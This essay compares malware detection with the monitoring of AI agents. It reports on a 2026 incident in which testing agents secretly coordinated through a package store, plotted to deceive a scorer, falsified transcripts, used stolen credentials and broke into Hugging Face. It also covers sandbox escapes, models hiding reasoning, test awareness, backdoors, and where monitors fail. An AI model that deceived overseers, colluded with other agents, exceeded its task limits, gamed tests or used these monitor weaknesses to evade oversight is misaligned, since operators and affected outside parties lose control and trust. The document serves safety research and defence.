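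|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | The user opens an email attachment |
| 14:02:09 | The attachment starts a program from an unknown publisher |
| 14:02:15 | The program deletes the computer's local backup copies |
| 14:02:20 | The program starts rewriting documents, ten per second |
| 14:02:30 | The program rewrites its hundredth document |

Suppose an antivirus product stops any program that rewrites 100 documents within a minute and leaves contents that look random. It would not need a signature for the program, but 100 documents would be encrypted before it acted, and staff would need a backup from another machine to restore them.

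To measure how random a file looks, a product can calculate its entropy, *H*:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the file's bytes with a particular value, and the sum covers all 256 possible values. If every value is equally common, *H* is 8 bits per byte. Plain English text usually scores between 4 and 5, and encrypted data scores close to 8. Compressed files such as photographs do too, so a sudden rise in a document's entropy is better evidence than a high score alone.

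Like ransomware, a backup tool opens thousands of documents in a few minutes, and if it encrypts its copies, their entropy is also close to 8. But it doesn't change the originals, so the rule wouldn't flag it. An archiving tool that replaces old documents with encrypted versions would trigger the rule. The company could exempt that tool, but then an attacker who gained control of it could encrypt files unnoticed.

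The company could also lower the threshold from 100 documents to 20, which would save 80 documents in this attack, but the rule would then flag more harmless programs that convert or compress files in batches.

### MITRE ATT&CK

Behavioural rules come from known cases too. The main catalogue of such cases is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE compiles from reports of real intrusions. It groups attackers' methods, called techniques, by the goal they serve. Encrypting files to deny people access is one technique, and deleting backups to prevent recovery is another. An entry lists groups and malware that have used the technique, along with suggested ways to detect it.

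Descriptions of behaviour are more general than signatures, so a rule based on one can cover many variants. A criminal can change every byte of a ransomware program, but the program still has to make files unreadable.

Criminals can also avoid detection by choosing a different action. In 2023 the group Clop stole data from organisations that used the file-transfer program MOVEit and threatened to publish it, without encrypting their files. A rule for detecting mass encryption would have missed these attacks, although a rule for detecting unusually large transfers might have worked. Behavioural rules are therefore better at detecting new variants of known attacks than new types of attack.

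MITRE also tests EDR products by imitating the methods of known attackers. In 2024 it added harmless activity to the test to see which products raised false alarms. CrowdStrike reported that in the 2025 round its product detected 100% of the attack activity and raised no false alarms. But MITRE builds these attacks from published accounts, so the result is weak evidence of how the product would handle an unknown technique. Participation is also voluntary, and Microsoft did not take part in 2025.

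AV-Comparatives' 2015 test, described earlier, ran frozen products against malware newer than their last updates. Its uneven results are therefore a better guide to how products perform on unfamiliar malware, although they are older.

### What action-only and reasoning monitors can see

An AI agent's transcript resembles the event record in EDR because it lists the commands the agent ran and their results. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

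Agents also run on ordinary computers, so ordinary security tools can catch some of their misbehaviour. In one UK AISI test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert.

Ambiguous actions are a problem for action-only monitors, as backup tools are for EDR products. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and it deletes a folder of test results. The folder might be out of date, or it might contain evidence that the agent's code doesn't work. A reasoning monitor can distinguish the two cases if the agent has written "these results would show that I failed", but EDR products have no comparable evidence.

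Both kinds of monitor are expensive if they use a capable language model. In the experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the text monitor judged each step by reading the transcript up to that point. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, a monitor that rereads everything has to process

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens,

about 50 times the length of the transcript. Saving the results of earlier processing avoids much of this work. A developer could also check only every tenth step, but might then learn of a harmful action nine steps too late. A reasoning monitor has more to read, because agents often write long passages of reasoning before they act.

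Probes are far cheaper, and they performed about as well as action-only monitors in the sabotage tests described earlier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that cost is one reason developers had not applied text monitors to the agents involved in recent incidents.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI writes that it has long monitored the reasoning of the coding agents its staff use, including in long-running sessions. It had put much less emphasis on monitoring research work, such as training runs and tests, which is where the incident happened.

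OpenAI has since expanded this monitoring and aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. The monitors check an agent's reasoning, individual actions and sequences of actions for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass security measures. Like ATT&CK, this list covers fairly general behaviours that people already know about.

OpenAI's process for handling alerts also resembles EDR. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These response-time targets don't show how much misbehaviour the monitors miss.

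OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an optional safeguard that checks some of an agent's actions before they happen. When an action requires extra permissions, a second model reviews the request and can block it or refer it to the user. This prevents harm more reliably than an alert after the fact, but it covers only actions that require extra permissions.

### The decline of visible reasoning

Reasoning monitors are useful only if models keep writing down the reasoning that matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in these monitors while acknowledging that they will miss some misbehaviour. It also warns that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

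In May 2026 UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, UK AISI had tested models before their release and found that several of the properties that make them monitorable were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some had weakened faster than the institute expected.

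*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports the institute's estimates of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. A monitor can't read a plan that the model never wrote down, and models are becoming able to make more complicated plans this way.

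Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

A monitor that reads only an agent's actions can miss misbehaviour. When testers told models to escape from weakly protected simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so without alerting such a monitor in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The testers used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor still caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

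OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers some explanations for the trend. Wang and colleagues studied how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training tended to be better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could give a model more control over its written reasoning, as could training on text produced by other models.

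These measures are indirect, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so. But Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more intelligent. Developers can't easily avoid this, because some of the improvements that make models more useful also cause the problem.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) sensors have a more reliable source of evidence than monitors that read an AI model's written reasoning. A program normally has to go through the operating system to open a file or make a network connection, and the sensor can record the request. A model has to write down its reasoning only when a problem is too hard to solve otherwise, and models can now solve more problems without writing it down.

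### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest known test of these ideas happened by accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without unrestricted internet access.

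Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated what happened. They attribute about 95% of the activity to an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and most of the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among these 198.

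On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a store of software packages that all the agents could use. Other agents found it and replied. More than 50 were taking part within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would examine their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, they organised research into how to deceive the scorer.

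About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI found that agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Which conduct was familiar

A security analyst or someone who studies cheating by AI models would find much of what the agents did familiar, but the message board much less so.

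| Conduct | Closest known category | Where evidence of it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Probing many connections on OpenAI's research network | Network scanning | A security alert on 27 June |
| Giving themselves administrator rights on the package store | Privilege escalation | Accounts and settings that staff found on 5 July |
| Logging in with other people's exposed credentials | Use of stolen credentials | Transcripts and Hugging Face's investigation |
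| Copying private data to outside services | Data theft | Transcripts and the copied files |
| Making forbidden solutions look legitimate | Cheating on a test | The agents' reasoning and messages |
| Setting up a message board with agents they were meant to be isolated from | No close match | The package store and the agents' reasoning |

The ATT&CK category closest to the message board is command and control, in which an attacker sends orders to computers it has taken over. But the first agent to post was asking for help, not giving orders. It also had permission to use the store, because agents needed the store to install packages. An action-only monitor that looked at one agent would have found a series of small, odd requests to an approved service.

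The group's later behaviour was also unusual. Some agents became coordinators and assigned work to others. Agents could object to a proposal by posting a veto, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Agents that thought their tasks were lost volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs. No single transcript would show all of this cooperation, so a monitor would have had to link events from different agents, as an EDR server links events from different programs and computers.

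### What the records would have shown

A reasoning monitor could probably have caught the message board without a rule about message boards, because the agents openly described what they were doing. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A monitor that recognises when an agent admits to exceeding its instructions doesn't have to recognise the particular way it does so.

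This openness may not last. Greenblatt's team found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts they read were clearly interested in falsifying records of their actions. But the agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, and seemed to assume the scorer wouldn't read it. The team suggests this could be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. Agents that expected a monitor to read their reasoning might have written something else.

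The package store contained the clearest evidence. Investigators found about 1.2 million entries that agents had used for messages or pieces of files. They could identify nearly 1,200 of the agents involved with a simple text search for the board's location and the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. This search worked much like a signature, and nobody could have written it before learning about the board. The volume of entries might have attracted attention sooner, but that would have required a model of normal use.

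Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, and agents sometimes communicated outside them. The investigators found that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of commands, which agents had created while testing ways to deceive the scorer. All the cases they found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. This claim is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a different record.

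EDR has a similar weakness, because malware that gains enough control of a computer can interfere with the sensor. For both computers and agents, it helps to keep a second record outside the monitored system's reach, such as a log of network traffic.

Even complete records would have been difficult to read. Greenblatt's team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent six days at OpenAI. The team used around $400,000 worth of AI processing, including repeated analyses, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI had to remove some safety filters from the model the team was using because they interfered with the analysis of hacking.

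That model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the plan. The investigators found no specific evidence that either reviewer was deliberately misleading them. But a developer that uses similar models as agents and monitors could miss misbehaviour that both regard as reasonable.

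### The alerts that came before the break-in

OpenAI had warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the package store since May, and OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June, the network-scanning alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

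The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator control. They took the store offline. OpenAI replaced it, closed the known security holes and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. The agents had set up a new board by the following day. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the messages.

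Hugging Face detected the attack itself, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity involving user identities and permissions. Its staff then took the usual steps for a compromised network. They stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 sections of the package store and began rebuilding the affected systems.

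Conventional security monitoring therefore partly worked. It caught network scanning and unusual use of permissions, both of which analysts know to look for, and the first of these alerts led people to the message board. But they treated the security holes as the problem and the messages as a curiosity. Detecting a new type of misbehaviour does little good if the people who receive the alert don't recognise the misbehaviour as serious.

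OpenAI believes its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. It also tested Codex's review system on some of the transcripts and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These results are plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying the incident, so the results come from a case it already knew. Its agreement with the outside investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their review, so their findings do not independently support the claim.

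A frozen test like the one described earlier would be fairer. It would also have to include the people who receive the alerts, because the staff on call in June knew about the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI is now drawing up rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

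## Detectors built and tested in artificial settings

The July 2026 break-in left an unusually full record of agents misbehaving without being told to. Most examples of bad behaviour come from safer, artificial settings. Antivirus companies run malware in sandboxes, and AI researchers stage deception and sabotage in simulated offices and on test servers. They build detectors from these examples, then use them on customers' computers or on agents doing real work. A detector can fail in real use because the program or agent behaved differently in the artificial setting, or because the detector learned to recognise the setting instead of the misbehaviour.

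### Malware that behaves harmlessly under analysis

Some malware checks for signs that an analyst is running it. If it finds any, it stops early or imitates an ordinary program, so it does its damage only on a victim's computer. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 40–80% of malware tries to evade sandboxes. Aonzo and colleagues write that the core ideas have been stable for decades, although attackers and defenders have both become much better at carrying them out.

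Harmless behaviour in a sandbox is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe. Evasion also makes classifiers harder to train, because some of the examples labelled malicious will be records of a program doing almost nothing.

### How much recall fell on users' computers

Kaya and colleagues measured how well a malware classifier works outside the sandbox. They used traces, which are records of what a program did in one run, such as the files it created and the other programs it started. An antivirus company had collected about a million traces from customers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 25,000 harmless programs and 900 malicious ones. The company's product had failed to classify any of these programs before they ran, so the malicious ones had caused real infections.

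The researchers also obtained traces of around 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs run in two commercial sandboxes. They trained three kinds of classifier from earlier papers, always on programs older than those in the test. The table gives approximate recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Source of training traces | Source of test traces | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% |
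| Sandbox | Users' computers | 17% |
| Users' computers | Users' computers | 49% |

Even the 17% is an overestimate, because the researchers had so few malicious programs from users' computers that they picked the best versions of each classifier using the test data. When they picked the versions using sandbox data instead, as a company without access to users' traces would have to, the best kind of classifier caught only 7–14%.

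Antivirus products can still catch most malware despite these figures, because behavioural detection is the last stage in a series, and signatures and other quick checks deal with most programs first. In the researchers' illustration, the early stages catch 95% of malware and the behavioural stage catches 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. If the last stage caught 17% instead, the total would fall to about 96%, and about four times as many infections would get through.

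### Why the sandbox results were too good

Part of the drop occurred because easy cases never reach the last stage, which leaves programs that are harder to classify than a typical collection. Only 4.8% of the malware in the sandbox test belonged to no known family, compared with 23.8% on users' computers. When the researchers gave the sandbox test the same mix of families as the users' computers, recall fell from 93% to 63% with the same classifier and sandbox.

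The harmless programs were also harder to distinguish from malware. Microsoft published 7.8% of them, and nearly all of these were updates to its antivirus product, which make sensitive changes to a computer. A classifier trained on users' traces had an AUROC of 0.875 overall, but only 0.626 when these updates were the only harmless programs in the test.

An AI monitor may face a similar mixture. If training and simpler checks have already removed the blatant cheating, most of the cheating the monitor sees will be subtle. It will also see harmless activity such as legitimate security work by agents, which can look much like an attack.

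Kaya and colleagues attribute much of the rest of the fall, from 63% to 17%, to programs behaving differently in different environments. Harder programs can't explain this part of the fall. They scored the difference between traces, with values near 0 meaning almost identical and values near 1 meaning almost nothing in common. For programs from the maker of the Opera browser, the average difference was 0.05 within one sandbox and 0.69 between users' computers. A launcher for the game platform Roblox never started a game in either sandbox, probably because there was no player to click on one, so a classifier trained on those traces had no examples of the program's main use.

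The classifiers also learned patterns that held only in the sandbox. The researchers found over 100 features that appeared only in malicious traces in one sandbox but did not indicate malware elsewhere. For example, one file name appeared in 9% of the programs from one sandbox, all of them malicious, but in 0.2% of programs on users' computers, none of them malicious. Such features seem to have come from applications that happened to be installed in the sandbox.

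Evasive malware tended to stop early in the sandbox, so the classifiers also learned to treat very short traces as suspicious. This improved their scores in the sandbox test, but on users' computers short traces were no more likely to be malicious than long ones.

Recall also fell when classifiers were trained in one sandbox and tested in another. With the best kind of classifier, recall was 61–70% when it was trained in the first sandbox and tested in the second, and 18–49% the other way round. A developer who tested in a different sandbox could therefore have discovered the problem but not its full size, because recall on users' computers was far lower still.

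### What helped

Some systems for handling drift leave unfamiliar traces unclassified. Kaya and colleagues tried this with a threshold that rejected 15% of traces from the training sandbox. It rejected 68% of the malicious traces from users' computers and 46% of the harmless ones. Recall on the remaining traces was still only 26%. Unlike drift over time, which builds up gradually, the mismatch between the sandbox and users' computers was present from the first day.

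Changing the training worked slightly better. The researchers matched the mix of malware families to the mix on users' computers, and trained the classifier to treat two traces of the same program alike even when they came from different sandboxes. Together these changes raised recall from 17% to 22%. For classifiers trained on users' traces, a similar approach that used less confident labels for disputed programs raised recall from 49% to 52%.

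Training on traces from users' computers helped far more than any of this, even with only about 500 malicious programs to train on. Recall was 35% with a quarter of the traces, 41% with half and 46% with all of them, so more data would probably have helped further. But even if every doubling kept adding five or six points, reaching 95% would take roughly 500 times as much data, and the gain from each doubling usually shrinks.

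The data came from one company over six months and is now eight years old, so the exact figures may not apply to current products. The figures are also for classifiers that used a record of everything a program did before it ended. A product that has to stop ransomware before it encrypts the files has less information to use.

### The argument that AI evaluation repeats the problem

Aonzo and colleagues argue that tests of AI agents are heading for the same failure. Their central point is that the tester is part of the agent's surroundings, so an agent that can examine its surroundings may work out that it is being tested and act accordingly. The results then wouldn't represent what it will do in use. They consider this plausible when an agent works over many steps, can explore through its tools, and has something to gain from appearing safe.

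They concede that agents and malware differ in intent, but their definition of evasion covers any tendency to behave differently under test that makes the test unrepresentative, whether or not malice is the cause. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave normally until a trigger, such as a different year, appeared in the prompt. The hidden behaviour survived ordinary safety training.

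That experiment shows that a model can behave this way, but the researchers had built the behaviour in. Malware evades detection because its developers want it to and can keep testing it until it does. Nobody builds an AI agent with that aim, so the comparison holds only if ordinary training produces similar evasion. The paper reports no new measurements of whether it does.

Its recommendations make sense even if the risk turns out to be modest. Testers should begin by listing what an agent can observe and what it might gain by behaving differently. They should run the same task in several versions of the test environment and report the worst result instead of the average. They can also connect the agent to systems that closely resemble the real ones while intercepting any irreversible action. If an agent starts investigating the test, they should treat this as a warning sign and limit its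 access. After release, they should repeat the checks at unpredictable times.

The malware results give some reason to doubt that varying the artificial settings is enough. When Kaya and colleagues trained classifiers on traces from both sandboxes, recall on users' computers was at most 17.5%, hardly better than with traces from one. The two sandboxes resembled each other more than either resembled a user's computer. Several versions of an artificial office could likewise resemble each other more than a real office, so the checks after release may be the most valuable item on the list.

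### How often models suspect a test

Recent models often reason about whether they are being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

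A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or behaving differently because of it. Anthropic tried to measure such changes in behaviour in its own audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had privately treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice.

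By this measure, awareness of a test affected 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these figures, objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because an affected choice could be anything from adding a remark about the scenario to abandoning a plan to steal data, and only the second would make the model look safer than it is.

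To find out whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, Anthropic could make the same scenario more or less realistic and see whether the model's conduct changes. Comparing the transcripts in which the model suspected a test with the others couldn't settle the question, because the most contrived scenarios probably provoke the most suspicion and may also provoke the most misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges as a limitation that awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes.

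An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could also mislead a detector. If the agent voices this suspicion in nearly every staged example of sabotage, a reasoning monitor or a probe could learn to treat it as a sign of sabotage, much as the malware classifiers came to rely on short traces. The detector would then do well on staged examples but worse on an agent that believed its work was real. Including harmless transcripts from the same scenarios would reduce this risk, because the agent would presumably be suspicious in those too.

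### Models that mistook real people for simulated ones

Some malware holds back its harmful behaviour while it is in a sandbox. In several incidents in 2026, by contrast, models did harm while reasoning that nothing around them was real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the open internet.

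In a separate incident, UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access while testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated the most serious of these actions. Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against people who had nothing to do with the test. When the investigators recreated the situation in a simulation, the model often concluded that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when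 asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The investigators found similar results with models from other companies.

A model's belief that it is in a test can distort the results in either direction. It may behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating an attack as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their advice seems right, because misjudging what is real is part of the fault.

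### Tuning a monitor on invented transcripts

Real examples of sabotage are scarce, so a developer might have a language model write some. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well a monitor chosen using synthetic examples works on more realistic ones. The monitor was meant to detect scheming, which they define as actively deceiving people about one's actions and intentions while pursuing misaligned goals.

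Researchers generated 2,000 transcripts, half of them harmless, in two ways. For the first thousand, one model wrote each transcript whole and a second model judged whether it could have come from a real agent. If the second model rejected a transcript, the first tried again, and most passed within three or four rounds. For the other thousand, one copy of a model played the agent while another copy simulated the computer's responses. In one of these transcripts, an agent sets up a hidden export of customers' data while repairing a bank's slow database.

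The test set contained 7,500 transcripts of agents running real code in sandboxes, with 1,500 from each of five settings. In half of the transcripts, the researchers secretly gave the agent a harmful side task, such as leaking bank details or disabling a log. A program then checked whether the agent had completed the side task. The researchers removed the side-task instruction and the agent's reasoning before the monitor saw the transcript, so all their monitors were action-only.

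They measured performance by partial AUROC, which counts only thresholds with a false-positive rate of at most 20%, since a monitor with more false alarms would be useless. If recall at false-positive rate *f* is *R*(*f*), then

partial AUROC = (1 ÷ 0.2) × ∫ *R*(*f*) d*f*, for *f* from 0 to 0.2.

The score is the average recall over that range. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that guesses scores 0.1 because its recall equals its false-positive rate. These scores are therefore lower than the same monitor's ordinary AUROC.

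The researchers built monitors by combining three language models with 15 sets of instructions, then picked the one that did best on the invented transcripts, without using any realistic ones. The chosen monitor's average recall on the realistic transcripts was 0.866 when they used the first batch of invented transcripts to choose it and 0.853 when they used the second. Instructions that did better on the invented transcripts also generally did better on the realistic ones.

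Further work on the instructions brought little improvement. The researchers revised them by hand after studying the monitor's mistakes, and also used software that rewrites instructions automatically. Revision helped when they started from a single plain sentence, but when they started from the best of the 15, only one attempt, a revision by hand using the first batch, gave a clear improvement. Others made the monitor worse on realistic transcripts because it was starting to depend on quirks of the invented ones.

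The limit also appeared with fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment with the open model Kimi K2.6, choosing the best of the 15 raised the score by 0.19, and fine-tuning the model on all 2,000 invented transcripts gave no significant gain beyond that.

Tuning a monitor on realistic examples did not remove the limit. The researchers kept 1,000 transcripts from the realistic settings out of the test and tuned a monitor on them. It scored 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83), no better than the monitors chosen with invented transcripts. Realistic data might still help, since the researchers did only one round of revision and the 1,000 transcripts didn't cover all the settings. But the gap between invented and realistic transcripts is evidently not the only thing limiting these monitors. Some sabotage may be hard to recognise from an agent's actions.

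This is quite different from the malware result, where training on traces from users' computers nearly tripled recall. One likely reason is that the malware classifiers learned only from their traces, while a large language model has already learned a great deal about sabotage. Choosing one of 45 combinations also gives it few chances to pick up quirks of the examples.

The other, less encouraging reason is that the realistic transcripts also came from sandboxes. The experiment therefore resembles moving a malware classifier from one artificial environment to another, which reduced recall much less than moving it to users' computers did. Storf and colleagues call their test "semi-realistic" and acknowledge that scheming in real use may look different. Nobody can yet fill in the remaining row of the table, because there is no large collection of sabotage by agents doing real work.

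### Filters with the same blind spots

Generated examples are often faulty. A model told to write a transcript of hidden sabotage may write one in which nothing harmful happens, so researchers use another model to remove faulty transcripts. This filter does almost the same job as the monitor, and it can have the same weaknesses.

Suppose a model writes 100 transcripts that all contain sabotage, and a filter keeps only the 70 in which it detects any. A monitor with the same blind spots will catch all 70, so its recall will appear to be 100%. Its real recall is 70%, but the test can't show this because the filter removed the 30 transcripts that the monitor would have missed.

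Storf and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the filter a description of the intended sabotage. The filter only had to check whether that particular act had taken place, which is much easier than detecting it without a description. It could therefore keep examples that were too subtle for a monitor without that information.

But a filter can't add what the generating model never wrote. The two models that produced the transcripts were also among the three candidates for the monitor, so a model that didn't think of a kind of sabotage when writing transcripts might also miss it when monitoring. The realistic test avoids part of this problem because people designed its settings and a program checked for harm.

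Even so, the realistic test excluded every run in which an agent had received a side task but had no confirmed success, about 49% of the runs with side tasks. The researchers could not reliably distinguish an agent that tried and failed from one that ignored the instruction. The scores therefore measure recall only on successful sabotage. A developer would also want to catch failed attempts, especially if the agent might try again.

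### What instructed sabotage leaves out

In the realistic test, the agents sabotaged their work because the researchers had told them to. Such a test can show that a monitor recognises a given act when an agent carries it out. It provides no evidence of how often agents would do this unprompted, and little evidence of what they would choose to do.

An agent assigned a side task pursues it even at a bad moment, whereas an agent acting for its own reasons might wait for a better opportunity or do something less dramatic. It might also start misbehaving while trying to finish its work, as the agents in the July 2026 incident did after finding their tasks impossible. Storf and colleagues chose clearly egregious side tasks and deliberately left out milder misbehaviour such as cheating on a test, although cheating is the misbehaviour researchers have most often seen from agents that weren't told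 to misbehave.

The instruction to hide a side task can also leave traces after the researchers delete it. Occasional comments in the agent's code about making something "subtle" were among the clues that helped monitors. The agent may write such comments because it has just been given that instruction. If so, the clue is a product of the experiment, like the file names that gave away malware in one sandbox.

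Unprompted sabotage would not necessarily be harder to catch. The agents in July, for example, discussed their plans openly. Testing with instructed sabotage could make a monitor look either better or worse than it is, and there is no way to tell which from the test results.

### Stress-testing a judgement about intent

Security teams usually test a detector by having people attack it and look for cases it misses, rather than relying on a fixed set of examples. This works if someone can establish, independently of the detector, that each missed case was bad.

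In a simulation, testers can check for harm directly instead of relying on the monitor. For example, they can see whether an agent leaked a password by looking at where the password went. Any leak the monitor didn't flag is a clear failure, however innocent the transcript looks, and the developer can use it to improve the monitor.

A misalignment classifier, by contrast, has to judge whether the agent knowingly did something its developers wouldn't want. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes test results to free up disk space, a program can confirm that the results are gone, but only the agent's written reasoning might reveal why it deleted them.

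A tester who searches for cases that the classifier misses will tend to end up with transcripts that contain no reasoning that reveals intent. As the search removes more evidence of intent, it becomes harder to be sure that the intent is still there. People can't agree on the resulting transcripts, and it is unclear whether the classifier was wrong to pass any of them.

Antivirus testers can usually be sure that a test sample is harmful. If they disguise known ransomware, it still encrypts files when someone runs it, so a product that misses it has definitely failed. An edited transcript has no similar function to check. Whether it records misconduct depends on the agent that produced it, and in a staged test that agent may be a cooperative model following a researcher's instructions.

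Testers could partly work around this problem in two ways. They could accept only cases that several experts independently consider clear, but the results would not show how well the classifier detects subtle misconduct, which is the main reason for wanting it. They could also ask whether the agent took dangerous actions, which a simulation can check, instead of asking about its intent. But this would flag honest mistakes and miss an agent whose bad intentions had not yet led to harm.

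A third option is to study the agent instead of a single transcript. In the example, the tester could run the agent again with a folder of results that show its code working. If the agent then left the folder alone, the innocent explanation would look much weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly reran the attack in simulated versions of the test and asked the model whether its targets were real. This approach is slow, so it suits investigating one incident better than testing a classifier on thousands of transcripts.

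### Gathering evidence where agents work

The malware results suggest collecting examples from the setting where the detector will be used. AI developers can do this to some extent by searching their own records. After finding its first three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic learned that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. One of these contained a fourth incident.

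The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about incidents involving internet access, but the search can't find sabotage that happens entirely inside the company's systems. Four incidents are also far too few to train or test a classifier.

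Access to real data is another obstacle, because antivirus companies and AI developers can't freely publish records of what their customers and staff do. Kaya and colleagues couldn't share the traces from users' computers, so they offered to run other researchers' detectors on the data themselves. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent testers work inside an AI developer and check specific claims about its monitors, for example that they cover every internal use of its models and would detect an agent that had gone rogue inside the company. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

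## Anomaly detection and lists of permitted actions

Computer security also has two long-standing approaches that need no examples of bad behaviour, real or staged. Anomaly detection models normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Allowlisting permits only the programs or actions that someone has approved. In principle, both can stop a new type of attack.

### Checking whether files have changed

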